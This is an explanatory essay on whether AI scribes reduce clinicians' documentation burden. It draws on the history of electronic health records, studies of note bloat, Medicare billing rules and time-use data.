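# Does automating clinical documentation reduce work or raise expectations?

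## What is a clinical note for, and what does an AI scribe do?

A clinical note records one encounter between a patient and a clinician. It covers why the patient came, what the clinician asked, found and concluded, and what should happen next. In the United States, clinicians write nearly all of these notes in an electronic health record (EHR), the software they also use to order tests, read results and answer messages. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified EHR in 2024, up from 9% and 17% in 2008.

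An AI scribe is software that records the visit and drafts the note for the clinician to check and sign. Vendors sell it as relief from paperwork. People made much the same promise about electronic health records, and notes then grew longer. Whether notes also grow longer with AI scribes depends partly on what notes are for, because people other than the clinician who writes a note usually need it too.

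### One note, several readers

The most obvious reader of a clinical note is whoever treats the patient next, often the same clinician some months later, and that reader mostly wants brevity. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, interviewed 45 people about a 2025 pilot in the English Midlands. One general practitioner (GP) complained that catching up on the last consultation took five minutes with the AI version, compared with 20 seconds with the GP's own brief notes. That is one doctor's estimate, but it fits another GP's remark that experienced colleagues write a line or two where newer ones write paragraphs.

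Hospital doctors in the pilot generally wanted more detail than GPs did. One described dictating a letter as a way of thinking, in which the doctor recalls the case and distills it into a narrative. For that doctor, writing the note was part of the clinical work. A few users also found that automated summaries did not help them remember the patient the way their own notes did.

The payer reads the note for proof that supports the bill. In the US, a clinician bills an office visit under a visit code (formally an evaluation and management, or E/M, code), and the code's level sets the price. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO, 2026) lists the average 2026 office price under Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, as $95.19 for a level 99213 visit and $135.61 for the next level, 99214.

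Those prices come from relative value units, or RVUs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigns each service units for the physician's work, practice expense and malpractice expense. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that a conversion factor, $33.40 for most physicians in 2026, turns the units into dollars, with an adjustment for local costs. A 99213 carries 2.85 units in total, so its price is 2.85 × $33.40, or $95.19. The factor drops to $32.63 in 2027, according to *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026). That would lower the price of the visit by about $2 if its units stayed the same. The units for the physician's own work, called work RVUs, matter well beyond Medicare because many employers use them to set salaries and productivity targets.

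CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), a billing guide, says that for most types of visit clinicians choose the billing level by the complexity of their medical decision-making or by time. The extent of the history and physical examination does not affect the choice, and clinicians must not base the level on the volume of documentation. But Medicare's contractors can ask for the record to confirm that a service was necessary and that the clinician reported it correctly. A clinician who expects that request has a reason to write down every problem considered and every result reviewed, including some that the next doctor does not need.

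Legal defense also encourages longer notes. Several doctors in the English pilot said they documented with a possible legal case in mind, and later counted the scribe's capacity for detail as a benefit for that reason. A lawyer could later ask about any symptom the patient denied having, so a longer note looks safer.

Quality schemes depend more on whether notes contain particular terms than on how long they are. The Quality and Outcomes Framework rewards GP surgeries in the UK for meeting standards of care, and primary care staff in the pilot worried whether the documentation would include the terms and details that the framework's coding requires. Medicare's equivalent is the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which adjusts payments according to performance scores. Pennic (2026) reports in *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule to Accelerate Value-Based Prevention* that CMS will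 phase out the system's traditional form by 2031.

Patients now read the note too. Patel and colleagues describe how rapidly patients' access to their own electronic records has changed over the past decade. A patient needs plain words and no abbreviations, which usually means more text than a colleague would want. Some patients will also give the note to a chatbot. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, half of the physicians who answered the question said they would sometimes or definitely want patients to use AI to review their last visit note.

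### From conversation to signed text

Dictation software transcribes what a doctor chooses to say for the note, whereas an AI scribe drafts the note from the doctor's conversation with the patient. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes this process as a pipeline in which each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can reach the draft.

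Clinicians in the English pilot typically greeted the patient, asked permission to record and started the recording on a desktop computer or a phone. They then mostly stopped typing. In an August 2025 survey of UK GPs, 63% of the 141 who used a scribe said they routinely sought consent (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI in primary care*). Most of those who did reported that no more than a tenth of patients refused. One GP who did not ask saw no difference from using a Dictaphone for referral letters. In the US, the law on recording conversations varies by state.

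The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Speech recognition software then converts the numbers into words. When people mumble or talk over each other, more than one wording may fit the audio, and the software picks a likely one based on the sound and on patterns in earlier data.

The software also has to work out who said what. It groups stretches of speech that probably came from the same person and assigns each group a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. If it attributes the clinician's question "any chest pain?" to the patient, the note can list chest pain as a symptom.

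A language model receives the transcript with instructions about format, such as including sections for history, examination, assessment and plan. It then writes the note piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation. Kuhn argues that "summary" is a slightly misleading word for the result, because the note reflects the instructions and the model's statistical patterns as well as the conversation. It therefore matters who controls the instructions. In the English pilot, clinicians kept wanting to adjust their own prompts, but the provider organization refused to let them use wording it had not approved.

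The recording lacks anything nobody says aloud, including what the clinician sees or feels during an examination and most of the reasoning behind their questions. Some clinicians adapted by narrating. One GP described announcing each step "as if there was a ghost in the room". Some thought saying their reasoning aloud was good practice anyway, while others found that it disrupted their conversations with patients.

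The draft appears in the EHR or, with a stand-alone product, in a separate app from which the clinician copies it into the EHR. The clinician then checks the draft against what people said and did and against their own knowledge, corrects it, and signs it. Drafts contain errors and omissions. In the pilot, clinicians also had to add information such as medication doses and reimbursement codes, and cut detail they did not want.

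Clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, as Kuhn says, including those that software drafted. A billing specialist may review the documentation and help choose the code, but CMS requires the clinician to make sure that the claim is correct and that the record supports it. The original audio would be the natural check on a disputed sentence, but *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. Without them, the main safeguard is the clinician's memory of the visit, which is a good reason to check the draft soon afterwards.

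### How many clinicians use one

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on whether a survey counts organizations or people. Among organizations, adoption looks nearly complete. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* describes a survey in which all 43 responding US health systems reported some adoption activity with AI-drafted notes. But "activity" is an easy standard to meet, and it doesn't show how many clinicians took part.

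*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) used a firmer count, taken from the records of Epic, the country's largest EHR vendor. In June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic, or 62.6%, belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. Those 1,744 hospitals were about 27% of all US hospitals, not counting adopters that use other software. The count includes hospitals where the rollout had not yet reached the doctors.

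Surveys of individual doctors give much lower figures. In the AMA's survey, which ran in January and early February 2026, 28% of physicians used AI for "billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes", up from 21% in 2024. That category is an imprecise measure of scribe use because it includes coding tools, and scribe users could equally well have ticked a separate category for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, which stood at 30%. In the UK, 14% of the 1,003 GPs in Blease and colleagues' survey were current users, though the sample probably leaned toward doctors comfortable with technology.

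The AMA's figures therefore give only a rough idea of how many US physicians were using a scribe at the start of 2026. The share is probably higher now. In the AMA survey, 61% of physicians who considered AI documentation relevant to their practice were using it or expected to be by the end of the year.

None of these figures gives the share of visits that clinicians record, which may be the most important number. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the rollout at Cleveland Clinic, notes that some benefits grow with that share and that definitions of adoption vary across studies. A survey can count a doctor who records every visit and one who uses the app only one day a week as the same kind of user.

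### Four ways to count the time

Claims about time saved mix up four quantities. Minutes per note is the time spent writing and editing one note. Documentation time is the total time spent on notes over a day or a week, which researchers usually measure with the EHR's activity logs. Total EHR time also includes orders, results, chart review and messages, and the part outside scheduled clinic hours is called after-hours record work. Total hours worked covers all work, including time with patients.

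Even careful papers conflate documentation with EHR work as a whole. Ekstrom (2026) writes in *Beyond Time Saved* that physicians spend about two hours on EHR tasks for every hour of direct patient care. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* gives nearly the same ratio, citing a 2016 time-and-motion study, but describes the two hours as "documentation". A scribe that halved note-writing time would save far more if the two hours were all documentation than if they included other EHR tasks.

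Suppose a doctor sees 15 patients a day and spends 15 minutes in the room with each, 10 minutes on the note, and 8 minutes on orders, results and messages. A scribe cuts the note to 8 minutes, and the clinic books one more patient. The doctor's time on notes falls from 150 to 128 minutes a day, but total work time stays about the same, at 496 minutes instead of 495.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
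| Minutes per note | 10 | 8 |
| Documentation time per day | 150 minutes | 128 minutes |
| Total EHR time per day | 270 minutes | 256 minutes |
| Total hours worked per day | 8 h 15 min | 8 h 16 min |

Every note is 20% faster, but the doctor has an extra appointment and goes home a minute later. An evaluation that measured only minutes per note would show a clear success. The extra patient might well agree, but the doctor's workload has not fallen.

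GAO mentions an average working week of 57 hours, 7 of them administrative, and a study in which scribes cut documentation time by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. The 20% applies only to documentation, not to the 57-hour week or the 7 administrative hours. In a study of 1,800 clinicians at five academic medical centers, which the trade site HIT Consultant summarizes, scribe users saved about 16 minutes of documentation time for every eight hours of patient care but only 13 minutes of total time in the record. Either other record work grew by a few minutes or the difference is noise. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports what looks like the same result, 13.4 minutes saved, along with about half an extra visit per week.

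Activity logs also miss work done outside the EHR. If a clinician corrects a draft in a stand-alone phone app and then pastes it into the EHR, the logs may not include the correction time. No log of EHR activity can measure total hours worked.

A scribe can therefore reduce the time spent on every note without shortening the working day. The question is how much of the time saved per note reduces hours worked, and how much goes into checking drafts, longer notes, other work in the record or more patients.

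## What happened to paperwork when medical records went electronic?

In 2005 most American medical records were still on paper. That year RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published the best-known case for replacing them. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated that widespread use of electronic records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year.

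Within a decade, the federal government had paid hospitals and doctors billions of dollars to switch to electronic records, and most had done so. The main studies began after the switch, so it is hard to tell whether doctors now do more paperwork than they did with paper records. But digital notes kept getting longer, and the time doctors spent in the electronic record was still rising in the years before AI scribes spread.

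### The savings forecast

The RAND team searched the literature for reported effects of health IT, scaled them up to the whole country, and simulated 15 years in which adoption rose to 90%. By the last year, efficiency savings came to $77.4 billion. Fewer drug errors added about $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion in outpatient care, for a total of just under $82 billion.

The largest expected savings came from shorter hospital stays ($34.7 billion), nurses' administrative time ($13.7 billion) and outpatient drug use ($11 billion). Paperwork in the narrow sense contributed little. In outpatient care, the team expected to save $1.7 billion on transcription and $1.5 billion by no longer fetching paper charts. The list of main savings did not include doctors' time writing notes. The team did count a cost to doctors' practices, a 15% loss of productivity for three months. A practice that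 saves on transcription needs fewer typists, so someone else, often the doctor, has to enter the text in the record. Doctors therefore had little reason to expect shorter days, even if the forecast had come true.

The estimate also depended on generous assumptions. The team defined "potential" savings as those available if providers adopted connected systems widely and used them effectively. When a study found that the technology had no effect or a harmful one, the team took this as a likely sign of poor or unfinished implementation, which would tend to push the estimate up. They noted that providers could use the efficiencies to improve care instead of cutting costs, in which case payers would save less.

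These caveats were easy to overlook. The summary slide in *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, 2005) set savings of about $77 billion a year against costs of about $10 billion and concluded, "Government should act now". The trade site Health Imaging lists the study's funders as Cerner, GE Healthcare, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox, some of which stood to sell the technology. PNHP's *Projected Savings from Electronic Medical Records Called Illusory* (2005) describes a commentary in the same journal issue as the study by David Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler of Harvard Medical School, who thought electronic records were unlikely to save much money.

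RAND revisited the forecast in 2013, when annual health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*, judged quality and efficiency to be only marginally better, "if that". The rise in spending alone doesn't refute the forecast, since spending might have risen faster with paper records. Their list of unmet conditions is more telling. Only about 40% of doctors had even a basic system. Competing products couldn't exchange data, few were easy to use, and many vendors designed theirs mainly to support documentation and billing.

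Kellermann and Jones defended their colleagues' analysis and blamed the systems and the way people used them. RAND's announcement, *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013), also described the gains as delayed. That defense makes the forecast very hard to test, because defenders can attribute any shortfall to a precondition that hasn't been met yet. At least one of the preconditions, widespread adoption, has now been met.

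### Paying for the switch

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 was part of that year's economic stimulus. It created incentive payments through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program mainly for people on low incomes. To qualify, hospitals and doctors had to show "meaningful use" of certified software. The trade outlet Healthcare Innovation reports that the stated aims were better care and lower costs.

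A physician could receive up to $44,000 under Medicare for adopting electronic records, according to CIO's *Feds have given $7.7B in EHR money to doctors, hospitals*. Those who did not adopt them faced penalties. By the end of 2013, the incentive program had paid more than $12.2 billion to about 4,400 hospitals and more than $5.5 billion to physicians, Schneider reported. The hospitals' total eventually reached about $21 billion.

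EHR adoption rose quickly. According to ONC, the federal health IT office, 16% of hospitals had an EHR in 2010, 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018. Adoption among office-based physicians rose more slowly, from 28% in 2010 to 51% in 2014. It then reached 77% in 2016, but ONC changed its measure between the 2014 and 2016 surveys, so some of that increase may come from the new definition.

Julia Adler-Milstein, a health policy researcher, examined whether hospitals would have switched to electronic records without the payments. Her study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in adoption from 2008 to 2015 at 4,268 hospitals that could receive the payments with the change at 851 that could not, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Before the payments began, adoption among the eligible hospitals was growing by only 3.2% a year.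 The study concluded that the law caused much of the later rise, and Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Adler-Milstein as saying "incentives work". The comparison is imperfect because the ineligible hospitals were different kinds of institution, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Still, adoption grew so fast after the payments began that it would be odd if the money had made no difference.

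The payments also influenced what the software had to do. Successive stages of meaningful use required hospitals to give patients electronic access to their information. According to *Impact of Health Care Policies on Patient Portal Adoption and Engagement*, this led to the widespread introduction of patient portals, the websites and apps where patients read results and write to their doctors. Rules under the 21st Century Cures Act, in force from 2021, extended patients' access to their doctors' notes. The law that paid for record-keeping software thus also created a new source of work for doctors, though patients began using portals heavily only during the pandemic.

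### What got better

Typed notes are legible, and several people can open the same electronic record at once from different buildings. A paper chart can be in only one place, and staff often don't know where it is. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* reports that staff in some studies felt they had less work because records were easier to access and communication improved.

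The same review describes a trial that measured mental workload with a standard questionnaire. EHRs did better than paper on all six scales during ward rounds and on five during team conferences. But the review also found extra work where systems did not connect, because staff had to enter the same information twice or check several sources against each other.

Safety checks were a large part of the original argument for electronic records. When a doctor enters a prescription electronically, the software can compare it with the patient's other drugs, display a warning before the order goes through, and track each later step. Hillestad and colleagues' RAND model suggested that electronic order entry in every hospital could prevent 200,000 adverse drug events a year. That was a projection from limited evidence, and in 2013 Kellermann and Jones wrote that studies had not shown the promised gains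 in safety. Later researchers, however, commonly credit electronic records with safer prescribing and closer adherence to guidelines. The checks can be worth having even if their effect is smaller than the model implied.

Electronic records often benefited people other than those who typed them. RAND's *Researchers Propose Changes to Improve Research About Health Information Technology* (2015) uses the Veterans Health Administration, the health system for US military veterans, as an example. The organization spends less on storing and retrieving records, and patients get more preventive care because the software prompts physicians to prescribe it. Each prompt also gives the physician one more thing to deal with during the visit.

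### Cheaper text, longer notes

Handwriting limits the length of a note. In *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes*, Frayha (2025) recalls that doctors writing by hand had to pick out the essentials of a patient's story, and nobody expected their notes to run to several pages. In an EHR, a doctor can add a paragraph with a few keystrokes.

Templates are the most common way to fill in a note without typing all of it. A doctor types a short command, and the software inserts a block of prepared text, such as the findings of a complete, normal physical examination. The doctor is supposed to change whatever doesn't apply. If the doctor skips that step, the note can describe an examination that never took place.

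When copying forward, the doctor starts from the last note and edits it. This makes sense for a patient whose conditions rarely change, but old statements stay in unless someone removes them. The software can also import data automatically, such as the whole medication list or every recent laboratory result. Frayha complains that this brings in all the results when only the significant or abnormal ones matter.

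The best evidence on how this affected notes comes from Oregon Health & Science University. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 200,000 patients who had made at least two primary care visits there and collected the notes from their office visits between 2009 and 2018. The 2.7 million notes, written by 6,228 authors in 46 specialties, covered about a third of all office visits at the center in that decade.

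The median note grew from 401 words to 642, an increase of 60%. The team also measured redundancy, the share of a note's words that appeared in exactly the same order in the same author's previous note on that patient. Redundancy in the typical follow-up note rose from 47.9% to 58.8% by 2018, an increase of 11 percentage points that is sometimes misquoted as 11%.

Multiplying the medians gives about 192 repeated words and 209 new ones in a typical 2009 note, and about 377 repeated and 265 new in a typical 2018 note. By this estimate, repetition made up roughly three-quarters of the extra length, though new text also seems to have grown by about a quarter. The estimate is rough because the team could calculate redundancy for fewer than half of the notes.

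Software data on how clinicians entered the text exist only for 2017 and 2018. In 2018, they typed 29% of the average note, copied 15% and took 56% from templates. Templates supplied almost four times as much text as copying, though copy and paste gets most of the blame for note bloat, the growth of notes through text that is redundant or not needed for care. A higher share of templated or copied text was associated with longer and more redundant notes.

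The Oregon center had used the same EHR since 2005 and 2006, so the study doesn't compare paper with electronic notes, and the growth it found was in addition to any effect of the switch. The study covers one institution, and its data stop just before Medicare began loosening its documentation requirements. Epic, the center's EHR vendor, estimated that its customers' notes doubled in length over the same years, though Rule and colleagues point out that Epic did not publish its methods.

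Clinicians who joined the center later also wrote longer notes. Note length rose 1.8% with each later starting year, so a clinician who started in 2018 would write about 26% more than a similar colleague who started in 2005. The researchers couldn't explain this, but newcomers may have learned what a normal note looks like from notes that were already long.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) did a larger study at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*. They searched 104 million notes of every kind from 2015 to 2020, including those by nurses and therapists. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in that patient's record. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates. Slightly more than half of those matched earlier text by the same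 author, and the rest matched text by somebody else.

The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. I would be wary of that trend

The collection starts in 2015. If the search compared notes only with others in the collection, the earliest notes had little to match, and some of the rise would have appeared even if nobody's habits had changed. The overall figure of about half is more reliable than the rise, though it may be too low because the method misses paraphrases.

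Steinkamp and colleagues think clinicians have good reasons to copy text from earlier notes. An EHR typically starts a new document for each visit and each clinician, as paper charts did. A fact that remains true for years therefore ends up further and further back in the record unless someone copies it into the latest note. Banning copying would leave the same information scattered over hundreds of short notes. They would prefer a shared document that clinicians update in place. Two of the paper's three authors had affiliations with health software companies, but the reasoning seems sound regardless.

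Both studies measured the length and repetition of notes, and neither shows that longer notes harmed patients. Both papers cite earlier work that connects copied text with outdated information and diagnostic errors, but neither counted such errors, and Rule and colleagues say they did not link note bloat to clinical outcomes. The burden on readers is more plausible, though it too is partly hypothetical. Steinkamp and colleagues calculate that a doctor with ten patients in a day would have at least 85 single-spaced pages to review. Presumably almost nobody reads all of that, so doctors could miss important information.

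### Where the hours went

Researchers began timing doctors in earnest once most doctors had an EHR. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues (2016) observed 57 physicians in four specialties for 430 hours, and 21 of them also kept diaries of their after-hours work. This study is the usual source for the figure of two hours of record work for every hour of patient care, but its category was "EHR and desk work", so the two hours include other desk work too.

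Two studies from 2017 used logs from electronic health record (EHR) software. Arndt, Beasley and colleagues combined the logs with direct observation and found that primary care physicians spent more than half of their workday, nearly six hours, in the EHR. Tai-Seale and colleagues (listed in the bibliography of Wang, West and Vaa Stelling's *Measuring Documentation Burden in Healthcare*, 2024) found that physicians split their time evenly between seeing patients and "desktop medicine". The results differ partly because the studies defined record work differently. In both, record work took up a very large part of the day, but neither study had a paper-based comparison group, so they can't show how much of that time the EHR added.

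Later log data show change better. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2024), in *More Tethered to the EHR*, followed 141 primary care physicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system from May 2019 to March 2023. They measured minutes spent in the EHR per eight hours of scheduled appointments, including EHR time in the evening or on days off.

| Activity | 2019–20 (minutes) | 2022–23 (minutes) | Change |
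|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 124.6 | 127.5 | +2% |
| Orders | 39.2 | 62.4 | +59% |
| Inbox | 57.4 | 71.4 | +24% |
| Chart review | 55.4 | 62.6 | +13% |
| Total EHR time | 362.9 | 391.3 | +8% |

Eight hours of appointments came with about six and a half hours of work in the EHR. After-hours record work rose from 146 minutes to 166, while the number of visits hardly changed. The timer stopped after five seconds without activity, so the true totals were probably higher, especially for reading.

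Notes took up more time than any other activity in the table but accounted for very little of the growth. When Arndt and colleagues recalculated the figures per full-time week, the increase in note time was no longer statistically significant, while total EHR time still rose from about 20.5 hours to 21.8. The four activities in the table grew by more than the total did, so time on something else must have fallen, or the software reclassified some activity. Notes made up only about a third of EHR time by the end of the period, so an AI scribe that only drafts notes would not help with the other two-thirds.

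Doctors used to delegate some of that other work, or could do it with less effort. On paper, a doctor could scribble an order and leave a clerk or nurse to process it. Electronic order entry works best as a safety check when the prescriber enters the order, because the warning then reaches the person who can change the decision. The doctor therefore also picks the dose, the quantity and the pharmacy from menus. Many orders need a coded diagnosis as well, which a billing clerk might once have looked up from a few handwritten words.

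The clearest increase has been in patient messages. In Wisconsin, requests for medical advice through the portal rose by 55%, from 9.8 to 15.3 per eight hours of appointments, while phone calls fell by only about 10%. Most of the increase in requests came in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they stayed high afterward.

National data show much the same thing. Holmgren and colleagues (2025), as summarized by epocrates, found that primary care physicians' EHR time rose from 10.6 to 11.3 hours a week after March 2020, and that it also rose for surgeons and other specialists. Phone call volume was stable, so messages did not appear to replace calls. AMA's *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up* quotes the study's conclusion that the extra messages are probably a "sustained, ongoing source of physician work".

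The newest figures, which run to the end of 2025, come from a team led by NYU Langone Health that analyzed more than 8 billion interactions recorded in Epic's software at 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that messages written by patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year. Phone calls fell 6%. Office visits rose 17%, but part of that increase is probably recovery from the pandemic, since visits were unusually low in 2020.

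Patients like being able to write to their doctor, and many of those messages probably save them a trip or an hour on hold. But most bring in no payment, and clinic schedules often leave no time for them. Physicians also receive automatic notifications in the same inbox. One physician interviewed for *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* called the inbox "the bane of a primary care doctor's experience". Other researchers have found higher burnout among doctors with more messages, but this correlation doesn't establish how much of the burnout the messages cause.

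Other recent studies in different settings confirm that record work remains heavy. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* (2025) reports that 3,232 clinicians at one large US health system spent a median of 307 minutes a day in the EHR. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* reports that EHR work took up 35% of the average in-person visit among 23 primary care clinicians observed at the Veterans Health Administration. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* reports that specialists' after-hours record work increased over the three years after their hospital in Edmonton, Canada, introduced a new EHR in 2019.

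Much of this work no longer depends on visits. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* compared primary care physicians who cut back on appointments with others who did not. After a year, monthly visits for those who cut back had fallen by 32.6% relative to the comparison group, but their EHR time by only 21.2%. Their remaining patients had become more complex, which explains some of the gap. Messages, results and refill requests also kept arriving on days without visits, when an AI scribe has no conversation to record.

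## Why did notes keep growing, and has any reform shortened them?

Billing can't fully explain why American notes are so long, although it is the usual explanation. From 1995 to 2020, the price of an office visit under Medicare depended partly on how many items the note contained. But those rules barely changed while notes were growing, and the average note still got longer after Medicare stopped counting most of the items in 2021. Other common explanations are software, fear of auditors and lawyers, and the habits doctors pick up in training.

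### How a note earned its price

In 1995 the agency that ran Medicare, then called the Health Care Financing Administration, issued guidelines on what a note had to contain to support each visit code. The agency and the American Medical Association answered physicians' questions in AMA CPT Assistant's *Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services Questions and Answers* (1995). They wrote that the guidelines were voluntary but that Medicare's reviewers would use them to check bills after payment. This gave physicians a strong reason to follow them.

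A second version of the guidelines in 1997 made the physical examination more exact. *E&M Services 1995 vs 1997 Guidelines* (2005), by Ohio's Bureau of Workers' Compensation, shows that a "limited exam" of the affected area became a count of one to five listed findings. Doctors complained that the guidelines were too onerous, and officials began another revision. In 2001, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) told its members that the health secretary had suspended that revision. Doctors kept choosing between the 1995 and 1997 versions for almost 20 more years.

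Both versions divided a visit into history, examination and medical decision making. For a returning patient, two of the three had to reach a given level. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020) lists what counted. The story of the illness had eight possible elements, such as location, severity and duration, and four of them made it "extended". The doctor could also ask about up to 14 body systems and the patient's past, family and social history.

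In *E/M Coding and the Documentation Guidelines*, Hill (2011), a coding consultant, reviews a real note about a 56-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure, both well controlled. The doctor recorded her blood pressure and weight, a clear chest, a normal heart and no swelling in her legs. Hill scores the visit as level 3, code 99213.

Now suppose the doctor adds that the patient has had diabetes for eight years, that her blood pressure is highest in the morning and drops when she eats less salt, and that she has no headaches. That supplies four elements of the story: duration, timing, a modifying factor and an associated symptom. The doctor also records the patient's pulse, general appearance, pupils, throat, thyroid, abdomen, liver and spleen, foot pulses and skin, which raises the number of findings that count from three to twelve.

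| Part of the note | Original | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| History | Brief: level 3 | Detailed: level 4 |
| Examination | 3 findings: level 2 | 12 findings: level 4 |
| Decision making | Low complexity: level 3 | Low complexity: level 3 |
| Visit code | 99213 | 99214 |

Her treatment is the same in both columns, and only the price of the visit goes up.

An auditor could still have refused the higher code for such a stable patient, because Medicare's overriding test was medical necessity. The Texas Medical Association warned doctors that a comprehensive examination would not justify a higher code for removing a splinter. But assessing necessity takes more judgment than counting findings. *Summer reading*, from ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists, says that the guidelines left decision making relatively vague, and that people felt this had led coders to rely on the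 parts that were easy to count.

Even so, the rules required less text than many doctors wrote. According to CMS's guide, a doctor who had asked about every body system could write up the relevant answers and add one line saying that all other systems were negative. "WBC elevated" was enough to show that the doctor had reviewed a blood test. For a returning patient, the doctor could note that an earlier history had been checked and record only what had changed. The rules gave doctors a reason to mention many things, but not to paste in a page of laboratory results.

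### Longer notes under the same rules

The timing also suggests that billing rules can't explain all of the growth. Medicare's counting rules were the same in 2018 as in 2009, yet the median note in the Oregon study grew by 60% in between. Rule and colleagues did find that notes for level 4 visits were 27.9% longer than notes for level 3 visits, as expected if doctors wrote to support the code, though sicker patients also need more explanation. But after they adjusted for billing level and for when each clinician had joined, notes still grew by 2.4% a year, or about 24% over nine years.

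Software is a more likely cause, because templates and copying let doctors add each item counted for billing with almost no effort. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the billing rules, though. Hill noted in 2011 that most electronic records based their templates on the 1997 examination rules, so a doctor who inserted a standard examination was also inserting a billing checklist. In Oregon, each extra percentage point of templated text was associated with a 1.6% longer note. Some of that association may exist because doctors use templates when they need a long note.

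Text can also get shorter when template use rises. *From Pen to Portal*, a study of urology clinic letters at a London hospital, found that letters became shorter after the hospital introduced an electronic record, even though doctors used templates more. The letters' average score on a 20-point quality checklist rose from 14.6 to 17.8. The study compared one department before and after the change, and clinic letters serve a different purpose from American progress notes. Still, the result suggests that a template's effect depends on what people decide to put in it.

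Training seems to have a separate effect on note length. Residents and fellows in Oregon wrote notes 26.3% longer than other clinicians' notes, and theirs were 7 percentage points less redundant, so copying their own earlier notes doesn't explain the extra length. Personal income doesn't explain it either, since trainees draw a salary. They may include more because they are still learning what matters, or because a supervisor will read the note. Newer hires also wrote longer notes, as the previous section described. Habits like these could stop notes from getting shorter once the original reason for their length is gone, but they don't explain why notes first became long.

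The evidence on law and audit is the thinnest. CMS's guide stated, "If it is not documented, it has not been done", and the Texas Medical Association attributed nearly the same words to coders, auditors and payers. This probably does lengthen notes, because a doctor can lose a payment or a lawsuit over a missing line, while an unnecessary one takes a later reader only a few seconds. But doctors in the English pilot also had legal cases in mind, and some experienced GPs there still wrote only a line or two, so fear of a lawsuit evidently doesn't lead to American-length notes everywhere.

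Notes may have grown partly because patients began reading them. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* compared cancer specialists' notes before and after patients could see them. Progress notes grew by about 500 characters, or five sentences, while notes from first appointments did not change significantly.

### The same software in other countries

Software alone does not seem to explain why American notes are so long. Lance Downing of Stanford and colleagues used data from Epic, which sells its electronic record in several countries, and found that American notes were on average four times as long as those abroad (White, 2018, *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking*). They thought the difference was mostly text for compliance and reimbursement, which notes in other countries seldom contained.

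Christopher Longhurst, a member of that team, later told a conference that the median note was 4,000 characters long in the US and 500 among Epic's international clients, an eightfold difference, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UCSD Health's CIO Examines Some of the Issues Around EHRs and Burnout* (2019). The fourfold figure may compare means rather than medians, or one of the two figures may be imprecise. American notes are much longer on either figure, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

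Longhurst added that the shortest notes in the US came from "capitated" organizations, which receive a fixed sum per patient and so gain little from a higher visit code. Their doctors also work under American malpractice law, so the law can't explain why their notes are shorter than other American doctors'. This evidence is only a remark in a talk, though, and capitated organizations differ from others in many ways besides payment.

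Holmgren and colleagues found that American clinicians spent an average of 40.7 minutes a day on notes, compared with 30.7 for clinicians elsewhere, according to ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR Than Counterparts in Other Countries*. Americans therefore spent only a third more time on notes that were, by Downing's count, four times as long. Automation partly explains why the difference in time was so much smaller than the difference in length, since software supplied 77.5% of the text in American notes and 60.8% abroad.

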